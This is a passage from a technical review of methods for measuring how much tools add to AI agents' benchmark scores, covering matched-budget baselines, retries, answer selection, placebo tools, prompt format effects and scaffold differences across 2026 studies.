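| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

Warming and LDB, the best agent, did not differ significantly in accuracy. Compared with warming, Reflexion cost 1.6 times as much, LDB 2.6 times and LATS 55 times. Reflexion and LATS also scored slightly below a single call to GPT-4. Escalation scored below GPT-4 alone because the example tests were a faulty check. A cheap model sometimes wrote a program that passed them but failed the hidden tests, and the run stopped without reaching GPT-4.

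These results show that the agents' HumanEval scores were not evidence that debugging and reflection help, because repetition explained the scores equally well. Debugging and reflection may still be useful. The benchmark also left little room for an agent to do better than a single GPT-4 call, which failed about 17 problems, so even a perfect agent could have gained only ten points.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

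*AI Agents That Matter* recommends plotting systems by cost and accuracy. A system is on the accuracy-cost frontier (also called the Pareto frontier) if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. The Princeton group also required the frontier to be convex, meaning that it never dips below the straight line between any two systems on it, because anyone can combine two systems by choosing between them at random for each task. Over many tasks, the combination's average cost and accuracy fall on that line.

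For example, a single GPT-4 call is below the frontier, even though it is more accurate than escalation and cheaper than warming. Using warming on a random 76% of the problems and escalation on the rest would cost the same $1.93 on average, with an expected accuracy of about 91.2%, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4. This argument holds for average spending but not for a strict limit on each task, because the more expensive system still costs just as much on the tasks assigned to it.

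An evaluator can estimate the equal-budget gain directly by drawing the frontier through the no-tool systems, including those that retry, and measuring how far the tool arm lies above it at the same budget, in whichever resource the comparison is meant to match. In the invented example with a perfect check, the gain is eight points if a run with tools uses as much of that resource as 1.7 attempts without them, and half a point if it uses as much as 3.3 attempts.

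Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that any tested baseline gives only a lower bound on the true frontier, so the distance above it is an upper bound on the gain. An evaluator can also underestimate the gain by trying many baseline settings and keeping the one that scores best on the test tasks, because that score is partly luck. Choosing the setting on one part of the tasks and measuring it on another avoids this.

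### Evidence from harder tasks

The Princeton group warned that reflection and debugging might help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. Later results are mixed, and some depend on a baseline that has free access to the grader.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, come closest to testing tool gain. They took 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and allowed two dollars per problem. One arm called the model repeatedly for complete solutions. The other ran SWE-agent, either once with the whole budget or three times with a third each. Repeated calls solved more problems at every budget, for every model and at all three levels of difficulty. They also did so when Dong and Shigida measured the budget in calls instead of dollars.

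However, a problem counted as solved if the Codeforces judge accepted any of the attempts. The repeated calls could give the judge up to 50 programs to test, while SWE-agent submitted one, or three when the budget was split. The result shows that independent attempts are a very strong baseline when a perfect judge can check every attempt. Their advantage would be smaller, or absent, for someone who can submit only once.

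Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for spending a large budget on a single task. The best method is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

where p is its chance of success and c its cost per attempt. If a try without tools succeeds 30% of the time and a try with tools 50%, the tools are worth using only if they less than double the cost (the exact factor is 1.94). The rule applies to one task at a time and assumes a perfect check. It can't be applied to average success rates, because on a task where p is 0 without tools, no number of cheap attempts will help.

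On many SWE-bench tasks, a model without tools has almost no chance of success, even if it retries from the same prompt, because the keyword search supplies none of the files that need editing. Retries therefore probably explain less of the gain from tools on tasks where the model has to find information than on self-contained puzzles.

Other studies compare elaborate agents with simpler ones instead of removing the tools. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tests agents on proposing research ideas. One design, which consults an internal panel of experts played by the model, makes about 21 calls per idea. Taking the best of three runs of a plain agent also uses about 21 calls, and this baseline scored significantly higher with three of four models. But the same procedure both picked the best run and produced the final score, which gave the baseline an advantage no user would have.

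Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a fairer design in *VRL-Bench*. Every method got up to six trials per task and stopped at the first success. All methods shared the same first trial, so they could differ only in what they did after a failure. In the baseline, the model retried with no memory of earlier trials. Reflexion beat this baseline in four of six model-environment combinations. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. The budgets were matched in trials but not in tokens, so the extra text Reflexion generated didn't count towards its budget.

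In another experiment, with 134 simulated household tasks, an agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the memory-free agent failed, and failed 13 that the memory-free agent solved. Their totals differed by only two tasks, but their results differed on 28. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reflection can commit the model to a wrong explanation of its failure, while a model that starts afresh may find another approach.

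The clearest evidence that elaborate software can add something that retries don't comes from penetration testing, in which agents try to break into deliberately vulnerable systems. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) ran Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice on 104 challenges. With GPT-5, Codex CLI solved 67.3% per run on average and 77.9% in at least one of the two runs, so a second run added more than ten percentage points. But two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, did better than the plain agent with the same model, and MAPTA also cost less per challenge than the plain agent with GPT-5.

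### Having a correct answer and choosing it

A baseline with several attempts needs a way to choose among them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, show how much depends on this choice. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, app workflows and terminal work, which they fixed before running any model. They tested five inexpensive models and counted every call towards the budget, including calls that only compared or criticised answers, which many earlier studies had left out.

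They split success into two factors. Let O be the event that at least one of the candidate answers is correct, and S the event that the submitted answer is correct. Since the submission has to be one of the candidates,

$$P(S) = P(O)\,P(S \mid O)$$

The first factor is coverage, which is pass@k for the available candidates. The second is conversion, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate for which the system submits a correct one.

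In programming, each of the five models wrote three programs for each of 100 tasks, then read all three and chose one to submit. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases (91% coverage), but the models submitted a correct one in only 376 (82% conversion). Yang and colleagues then chose from the same programs by submitting whichever passed the most of the example tests published with the task. This gave 453 correct submissions (99% conversion) and cut the cost by 12 to 49% because it needed no judging call.

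A single attempt had produced 419 correct programs, so writing three and letting the model judge them lost 8.6 percentage points and used several times as much compute. Much of the loss came from judging calls that returned no usable choice, which the benchmark counted as failures even when correct programs were available. When the researchers submitted the first available program in those cases, the result rose to 437, which was 3.6 points better than a single attempt. Using the example tests to select the program instead gave a gain of 6.8 points.

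The same candidates produce a baseline 8.6 points worse than a single attempt or 6.8 points better, depending on how the software selects one. An evaluator who gives the no-tool arm extra attempts but a poor selection step could therefore overstate the tool gain even though the budgets match. Yang and colleagues tested the alternative selection rules after the main runs by replaying them on saved programs, so the exact gains might differ in a new trial. But the records clearly show that the largest error came from discarding finished programs because the judge gave no answer.

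Mathematics problems have no example tests to run, so the choice was between a majority vote and a judging call with the same fallback. Across 292 sets of answers, voting gave 182 correct submissions and judging gave 186, a difference within chance. Voting cost 12 to 21% less. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar difficulty with agents. Parallel runs raised pass@k but brought limited practical gains, because agents often couldn't identify which of their runs had succeeded.

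For a buyer, the missing baseline may be a different model. At full prices, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of SELF-POT's 60 mathematics problems at $0.176 each, using three answers and a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 at $0.103 each with a single answer. In programming, Flash was the better buy because it solved 99 of 100 tasks in one attempt at $0.013 each.

### Is a feedback check a tool?

In the HumanEval retry baseline, the model never calls a tool, but the scaffold runs its programs against the example tests. Whether this counts as a baseline without tools depends on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator measuring what running code adds should include this check only in the tool arm, but one measuring what the model adds by operating the tool itself should include it in both arms. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts calls to tools and to outside checks as a separate resource and reports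 it beside tokens and money, so a reader can see which comparison an evaluator has made.

An intermediate arm can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of checking. In the invented example, suppose the no-tool arm writes five answers and submits the most common one, without any outside check. It would solve 34 tasks if the wrong answers to a task always agreed, and 46 if they never did. Five attempts with a perfect check solve about 49, and the tool arm solves 50. So repetition alone accounts for 4 to 16 of the 20 points and the check for 3 to 15, which leaves half a point for everything else the model does with the tool. This kind of voting works only where answers are easy to compare, which is rarely true of whole programs.

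A baseline can fairly include a check, whatever its label, only if users would have it too. Programmers often have some example tests, but they don't have a hidden grader's verdict on a new problem. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared independent attempts with attempts in which the model saw feedback on its earlier failures. On one test of specialist reasoning, independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 50% within five attempts with feedback. Repetition can't explain a difference that large. But in some set-ups the model writing the feedback could see the grading criteria, and they found that this feedback tended to repair far more of the failed requirements. Such gains may therefore come partly from information about the grader.

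### Tasks that cannot be restarted

The repetition formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same point. For an agent, this means restoring both the model's context and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always undo changes to the context by deleting text, but can only partly undo changes to the world. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others have no exact inverse, but a further action can compensate for them. The rest can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

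Restoring the context before a retry matters because a failed attempt left in the prompt can mislead the model. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, tested GPT-4o on 23 arithmetic problems that a smaller model had failed. It solved 73.9% of them from a clean prompt and 39.1% when the prompt included the smaller model's failed reasoning. The sample is small and the models are old, but the result shows that a retry is not an independent attempt if the prompt still contains the failed one.

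An evaluator can reset a test environment between attempts, but a user can't reset the world after an agent emails a customer or buys the wrong item, so pass@k from a resettable environment overstates what retrying would achieve in use. SELF-POT therefore allows no resets in its agent tasks. Instead of making repeated runs, the model drafts several plans, chooses one and carries out only that one. On the app workflows, this scored 4.2 to 4.6 points lower than starting work directly. For two of the five models, however, most of these runs broke down before any plan was carried out, so the result is weak evidence on whether comparing plans helps.

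Irreversible actions also make the two arms unequal. A written answer can be discarded without consequence, so the no-tool arm can make several attempts where the tool arm gets only one. If both arms can do the task, the right baseline for a single run with tools is therefore several written answers with a realistic rule for choosing among them.

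## Separating the tool's effect from the prompt and the calling format

Even when two arms have equal budgets and numbers of attempts, their prompts differ, because only the tool arm's prompt describes the tools and the format for calling them. The model in that arm also has to choose between calling a tool and answering directly, and changing one word in the prompt can change its choice. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ only in their verb. The prompt with an execution verb led to a tool call, while the one with an analysis verb led to a direct answer.

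The evaluator also decides whether the tool is optional or required. *To Call or Not to Call* therefore runs each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the tool optional. The measured gain can differ between the last two, because a required call may spoil an answer that the model would have got right by itself.

Changes to the prompt and the calling format can raise or lower the score before the tool has returned anything. The gain attributed to the tool is then too high or too low, depending on which arm the changes favour.

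### From plain reasoning to a working calculator

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the losses they had found with a calculator by adding the parts of the tool arm one at a time. They took 500 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and used five versions of each: the original and four with added sentences, such as a similar sale by a different person. Three models worked through all 2,500 versions under a chain of four conditions:

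1. In plain reasoning, the model works through the problem in text and then answers.
2. In the function-calling style, the prompt takes on the format used with tools, but there is no tool.
3. With the no-op tool, the model can call a calculator but gets nothing useful back.
4. With the full tool, the calculator works.

A fifth condition, outside the chain, replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer.

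| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Function-calling style, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| No-op tool | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that returns the answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the three steps of the chain add up to the whole difference between plain reasoning and the full tool:

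$$-0.6 - 54.2 + 21.4 = -33.4 \text{ points}$$

The model scores 21 points higher with the calculator than with the no-op tool, but 33 points lower than with plain reasoning. The 21-point difference measures how much working output helps a model that is already going to call a calculator. The deployment gain is −33 points, because that is the change a user would get by switching from plain reasoning to this set-up. Someone who reported only the comparison with the no-op tool would be recommending a calculator that makes the model much worse.

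The distracting sentences didn't cause the loss. On the original problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% by plain reasoning and 51.2% with the calculator, a larger loss than on all versions together. The other two models also lost more on the original problems.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 54-point drop to the overhead of the calling protocol, but judging by their prompts, other things seem to have changed too. The plain-reasoning prompt instructs the model to think step by step before writing anything else. The calculator prompt forbids mental arithmetic, and its answer template puts the final answer before the explanation. If the no-op condition used the calculator prompt's instructions, as the design implies, the model had to leave all arithmetic to a calculator that didn't work. The drop would then include the effect of forbidding mental arithmetic as well as the effect of the calling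 format.

Even with a working calculator, Qwen3-4B made only 1.4 calls per problem on average, though many problems take several steps. In 700 of its 1,198 failures, the main symptom was too few successful calculations. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with a small classifier that predicts when an agent is about to stop too early, and a scaffold that then prompts the agent to check its work and calculate again. On problems not used to train the classifier, Qwen3-4B rose from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when it also had to explain its plan in words before recalculating. Plain reasoning scored about 83% on these problems. Most of the loss therefore came from the way the agent was run, although the extra steps also gave it more tokens.

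GPT-4.1-mini had a different problem, because it scored only 82.2% even when the calculator returned the correct final answer. That is 8.5 points below plain reasoning. Better calculation can't recover those points, because the model already had the right number and submitted something else.

### Whether a no-op tool is a fair placebo

A no-op tool is an imperfect placebo because the model, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can see that the tool has returned nothing useful. The model may then repeat the call, guess, or treat the empty result as information. Testing against a no-op tool therefore compares a working tool with a broken one, which overstates what the tool adds if the model would have done well with no tool.

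The no-op tool lowers scores more when the model needs a working tool more. Zhang and colleagues ran the same chain on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The passages were in the prompt, so a model could answer without the search tool. Moving from the function-calling style to a no-op tool lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.8 points and Qwen3-32B's by 1.9, compared with 37.9 and 27.6 on arithmetic. If writing calls in the required format reduced scores by a fixed amount, the drops would not vary this much between tasks.

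A tool that returns no information can also help. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) describes one that gives Claude a place to write down its reasoning during a task. Willison (2025) reproduces the definition in a blog post of the same name. According to that definition, the tool obtains no new information and only adds the thought to a log. On the retail tasks of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, adding the tool and changing nothing else raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%, according to figures collected by the tutorial site Learn Prompting. On the airline tasks the rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but the researchers had also added a prompt with examples of how to reason, so the 20-point gain can't all be attributed to the tool. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because it offers similar benefits.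 This is consistent with the tool having helped by giving the model room to reason.

So a placebo tool can lower the score by hindering the model or raise it by giving the model more room to reason. The calculator stub lowered the score, but an evaluator can't predict the direction of the effect from the label "no-op".

A prompt that describes the tool but forbids its use might also serve as a placebo. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They ran two models that read images on six benchmarks of fine visual detail.

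| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the tool | 48.4% | 53.0% |
| Tool described, calls forbidden | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| Tool available | 42.2% | 61.2% |

Qwen3-VL's tool gain is 8 points when measured against the prompt that doesn't mention the tool and 21 points against the prompt that forbids it. Ma and colleagues reject the forbidding prompt as a baseline because it would count recovery from an artificial restriction as a benefit of the tool. Their argument also applies to the calculator stub. Such conditions help locate a loss, but the gain should be measured against a no-tool arm with a prompt written for working without tools.

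### When the no-tool arm is off its habits

A good prompt may not be enough for a fair test without tools if training has accustomed the model to using them. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was asked what a glove in a street-food picture was made of. It wrote a program that only reloaded and displayed the picture, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try. If training has made such steps routine, forbidding them puts the agent in unfamiliar conditions, even when the steps contribute nothing.

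Guo and colleagues tested two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to edit images or calculate. The 15 benchmarks covered photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. The researchers ran each agent once as released and once with a prompt that forbade code. For comparison, they also trained a text-only model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using examples from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's but with the tool calls rewritten as ordinary reasoning.

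Thyme's results on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, show that the prompt alone can lower the score. Telling Thyme not to use code reduced its score from 47.3% to 41.6%, a net loss of about 220 tasks. But when code was allowed, Thyme called a tool in only 123 runs across all six mathematics benchmarks, so at least 100 of the lost tasks must have involved no tool call even then. The 5.7-point drop therefore mostly reflects the instruction not to use code rather than the value of the tool.

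The text-only model helps explain why DeepEyesV2 scores lower without tools. On TreeBench, which tests reasoning about objects in photographs, DeepEyesV2 fell from 41.5% to 33.1% without tools. The text-only model scored 42.2%, so the tasks don't seem to require tools, and the drop seems to come from DeepEyesV2's reliance on them. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 fell from 88.1% to 83.3%, but the text-only model scored only 83.4%, so the tool may have helped there. The comparison is imperfect because the text-only model used only 30,000 of the 82,000 examples available for reinforcement learning, and a different model had rewritten its reasoning examples.

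Forbidding tools doesn't always lower scores. On WeMath, another mathematics benchmark, DeepEyesV2 improved from 37.8% to 43.1% without them. Ma and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained two copies of each model with the same procedure, one with the crop-and-zoom tool and one without, then tested both without the tool. Training with the tool didn't noticeably lower accuracy in this test. The Qwen2.5-VL copies scored 63.6% and 64.4%, and the Qwen3-VL copies scored 68.1% and 67.8%.

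In the same experiment, Ma and colleagues tested each model with and without the tool throughout training. By their measure, changes in the tool gain (the difference between the two scores) made up only 30% of the total movement in scores for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest was change in the score without the tool. Qwen3-VL's tool gain shrank because its score without the tool rose faster than its score with it. Comparing the final agent with the original model would credit the tool with all the improvement. Lin and Xu's comparison of solved problems has this weakness, although they had also trained a text-only copy on the same 10,000 problems.

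### Keeping only the call or only its result

Guo and colleagues also edited recorded runs to find out which part of a tool call mattered. In the format-only condition, they kept the agent's code but replaced the output with an empty placeholder, and the agent then wrote its final answer. In the result-only condition, they removed the code and kept the output. Editing the runs requires no retraining or ban on tools, and it preserves the reasoning the agent had already written.

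DeepEyesV2 did worse without its code than without the output:

| Benchmark | Full run | Format only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| WeMath | 37.8% | 36.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that DeepEyesV2's behaviour follows the calling format more than the returned result, but the code also records some of the model's reasoning. To write a program about a chart, a model has to read off the values and decide what to do with them, and that work stays in the transcript when the output is removed. The result-only condition deletes that work along with the code and leaves a number with no explanation of where it came from, so it is as unnatural as a no-op tool. A safer conclusion is that once the agent had written its code, the returned results added about one point on ChartQA and about four on MathVerse.

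Both edits left Thyme's scores close to the full run's. The researchers also measured agreement, the share of tasks on which two conditions were both right or both wrong. On mathematics, the edited runs agreed with Thyme's full runs on only 88.8% and 89.6% of tasks. Fewer than 1% of those runs contained a tool call, so the edits can't have caused disagreement on a tenth of the tasks. The most likely cause is ordinary variation between runs.

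### Comparing which tasks each arm solves

That variation matters for the paper's best-known finding. Either the agent's tool-free run or the text-only model also solved 93.2% of the tasks that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. Guo and colleagues infer that tools do little to expand what these agents can solve.

But the non-tool side had two chances at each task, and an agent that runs twice doesn't solve exactly the same tasks both times. Let p_i be its chance of solving task i. The expected overlap between one run and a single rerun, and between one run and the combined successes of two reruns, is then

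$$\frac{\sum p_i^2}{\sum p_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum p_i\,[1-(1-p_i)^2]}{\sum p_i}$$

In the invented example, suppose the agent with tools always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, solves another 20 half of the time and never solves the rest, for an average of 50. On average, one rerun would solve 90% of the tasks solved in the first run, and at least one of two reruns would solve 95%. The remaining 5% would look like tasks that only tools can solve, although all three runs used the same tools.

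The tool-free run alone solved about 85% of the tasks that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, and about 91% of those Thyme had solved with tools. Including tasks solved in the second non-tool setting raises these shares to 93.2% and 96.0%.

The 91% overlap between Thyme's runs with and without tools provides almost no information about the effect of tools. Thyme called a tool in 804 runs and solved about 16,900 tasks, so at least 95% of its successes involved no call. Its tool-free run was close to a rerun under a different prompt, and such a rerun would produce the same overlap.

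DeepEyesV2 is more informative because it called a tool on almost every task. Without tools, it solved about 78% of the mathematics tasks it had solved with them. Thyme's edited runs give a rough estimate of how much results vary by chance. If their disagreements with the full run split evenly between tasks gained and tasks lost, a rerun of Thyme would repeat about 89% of its successes in mathematics. Turning tools off therefore seems to have changed which problems DeepEyesV2 solved by more than chance would, though an estimate from Thyme may not apply to DeepEyesV2. The changes nearly cancelled out, with tools turning 11.4% of the mathematics answers from wrong to right and 11.6% from right to wrong. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores varied by at most 1.3 points, but an agent could get similar scores while solving different tasks each time.

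High overlap is also unsurprising when the model solves most tasks without tools. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 673 problems with the working calculator that it had got wrong with the no-op tool. Plain reasoning solved 89.6% of these. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the calculator's help was largely redundant, but plain reasoning solved 85.4% of all the problems, so any selection of them would probably have shown a high overlap. Their error counts are more informative, and imply that with the calculator the model solved 117 problems that plain reasoning had missed but failed on 951 that plain reasoning had solved.

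Ma and colleagues break the tool gain down further by recording whether the model called the tool. Let F and S be the tasks that the model fails and solves without tools, C the event that it calls the tool when one is available, and R and W a right and a wrong answer in that condition. Then

$$\Delta = P(F,C,R) + P(F,\bar C,R) - P(S,C,W) - P(S,\bar C,W)$$

where $\bar C$ means no call. The second and fourth terms count answers that changed although the model never used the tool. They include the effect of describing the tool in the prompt, as well as random variation. For Qwen3-VL, each was only about one percentage point.

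A fair test of whether tools let a model solve new problems would run it several times with and without tools, then compare the overlap in solved problems between the two conditions with the overlap between reruns of the same condition. Lin and Xu partly addressed this by making 256 attempts per problem, which left much less room for luck. Their tool-using model still gained far more problems than it lost, though its extra training may explain part of that.

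### Removing some of the tools

An evaluator can avoid many of these difficulties by removing particular tools from an agent that keeps the others. The model still works as an agent, and most of its prompt stays the same. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, go down to the level of a single call. They define its marginal tool utility as the change it makes to the chance of success:

$$u_i = \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i-1]$$

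An evaluator could directly estimate how much a tool call changes the chance of success by restarting the agent many times from just before the call and just after it. Because that takes many runs, Iskandar and Gamez instead had GPT-5.4 judge whether each call had raised the chance of success. They scored each tool by subtracting the number of calls judged unhelpful from the number judged helpful.

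Their test used 25 tasks in which an agent repairs software using three sources: system logs, a chat archive and tickets describing bugs and features. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the logs scored +25, the chat archive −35 and the tickets −30. The researchers then compared these scores with the number of tasks the agent solved when some sources were missing.

| Sources available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
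|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The pattern fits the judge's scores, and Iskandar and Gamez got the same totals when they ran each set of 25 a second time. But the logs account for only three or four tasks, too few to rule out chance. The researchers also removed the chat archive and the tickets together and never removed the logs alone, so the experiment can't show whether the other two sources could have replaced the logs.

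This problem affects any attempt to value tools one at a time. If an agent can download a file with either a browser or a shell, removing one of them doesn't hurt its performance, so both look worthless, even though removing both would stop the work. A tool's value depends on which others remain, just as the split of credit between tools and tokens depends on which the evaluator adds first.

Counting calls is also a problem because it gives a call that solves the task no more weight than one that helps slightly. The tickets scored −30 for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the judge rated 23 of the 76 calls useful. A tool with many wasted calls and one that solves the task would get a negative score but still raise the success rate.

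Wasted calls are common in other settings too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a simple classifier to predict whether a model needed a tool, based on the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. Steering the model with these predictions cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. More than a third of the calls therefore added little accuracy, even if the tools as a whole added more.

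### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. The two image agents and the models in Ma and colleagues' study are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-4.1-mini was a cheap model even when it was new. Size made a difference in the arithmetic experiment, where the calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 33 points but Qwen3-32B's by only 16. However, the part of the drop caused by putting the prompt into function-calling style was greater for the larger model, at 12.8 points compared with 0.6.

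The overall loss doesn't carry over to stronger models on harder problems. In *MathConstraint*, the six frontier models gained 28 points on average from a Python interpreter, even after any losses from the calling format. A calculator could not have produced such a gain on school arithmetic, because plain reasoning already solved 85 to 91% of the problems.

For leading models, the bias may well go in the opposite direction. Developers now train them extensively to use tools, so the calling format should hurt their performance little, and working without tools should be less familiar to them. Ma and colleagues' results hint at this. Qwen3-VL, which had learned to use the crop-and-zoom tool before its release, lost 13.0 points when the prompt described the tool but forbade calls. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no such training, lost 5.8. The two models differ in other respects, so the comparison is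 only suggestive. If the pattern holds, current models would be at a disadvantage in the no-tool condition, and the measured gain from tools would be too high. None of these studies ran the four-condition chain on a leading model of late 2026, which would take only two more conditions than an ordinary comparison with and without tools.

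## Differences between scaffolds, and scaffolds fitted to a benchmark

Besides setting the prompt and the calling format, the scaffold controls what the model sees throughout the task, which errors it can correct and when the run ends. Two tool arms with the same model, tools and tasks can therefore score very differently, so the measured tool gain depends on which scaffold the evaluator used. The gain will also be too high if developers have fitted the scaffold to the benchmark's tasks.

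### What a scaffold changes during a run

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues built three scaffolds for repairing SWE-bench bugs, each with a limit of 50 steps:

- The minimal scaffold puts the whole history into every prompt, up to about 200,000 tokens. It describes every available tool at length, passes on error messages unedited and never repeats a failed tool call.
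- The improved scaffold keeps the prompt to about 32,000 tokens by summarising older steps and using a keyword search to bring back up to five that look relevant. It offers only the tools that suit the task, puts errors into a fixed format and retries after timeouts and similar failures.
- The full scaffold adds checks. The model reviews its work at each step, software watches for repeated actions and contradictions, and the scaffold can return to an earlier saved state when it detects a problem.

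The run records suggest how these differences affected the results. Under the minimal scaffold, models often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke a test that had previously passed. The full scaffold caught failed edits and test commands that had run no tests, in time for the model to correct them.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, wrote a simple scaffold and measured the effect of single parts by switching them off one at a time. The 107 medical tasks involved calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and handling hospital paperwork in a browser. Without summaries of older steps, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. The study set that limit low enough to make summaries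 necessary. Commercial and open-source scaffolds running with the models' normal limits used summaries in only 2 to 5% of runs.

Other parts helped one model and not another. When the researchers removed the written plan the scaffold displayed at every turn, gpt-oss-120b's success rate on the browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero and its median run length from 177 turns to 63. Qwen's success rate on those tasks didn't change. In another test, the model had to find each tool through a search function and then call it through an intermediary. Qwen tended to call the tools directly by name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks and tripled token use, though the score stayed the same.

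Stopping rules affect scores because a run can end without an answer. Wang and colleagues also ran five models under five existing scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only two to six points. A model without tools writes one response, so it nearly always gives an answer. A scaffold that lets runs end unanswered therefore makes the gain from tools look too small.

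### One model under two scaffolds

The most widely quoted gaps come from a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks they used both a specialised scaffold and a generalist one, which has the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper for a 34-point gap between two scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The paper's results table doesn't include that model, but both scores appear on the leaderboard's web page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*. The other rows below come from the paper.

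| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% ($506) | 34% ($128) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | 54% ($1,600) | 46% ($400) |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% ($259) | 6% ($87) |
| o3, medium effort | 46% ($483) | 0% ($586) |

In four of the five rows SWE-agent also cost about three to four times as much, so part of the gap may come from a larger budget. These costs exaggerate the difference because they ignore SWE-agent's discount for cached text. A larger budget does not explain the result for o3, which repaired 23 of 50 bugs under one scaffold and none under the other, at a higher cost. It probably failed to work with the second scaffold's format or tools, so a tool gain measured with that scaffold would be almost no evidence of what tools can do for o3.

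The generalist scaffold is sometimes better. On GAIA, a set of questions that combine web search with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% with it and 30.9% with a specialised research scaffold that cost 2.5 times as much. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a scaffold that did well on other benchmarks will show what a model can do on a new one.

Most entries are single runs on 50 tasks, so small gaps mean little. The leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* combines two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 under SWE-agent, which solved 54% and 68% of the tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference of eight points, like the one in the table for the same model at high effort, but is very unlikely to produce one of 34 points.

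By 2026, good scaffolds differed less in their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.8% with Claude Code and 83.4% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Vals AI's archived results show three models at 96 to 97% in September 2026 with the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold, so no other scaffold could add more than four points to their scores. Harder benchmarks leave more room for scaffolds to raise scores. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

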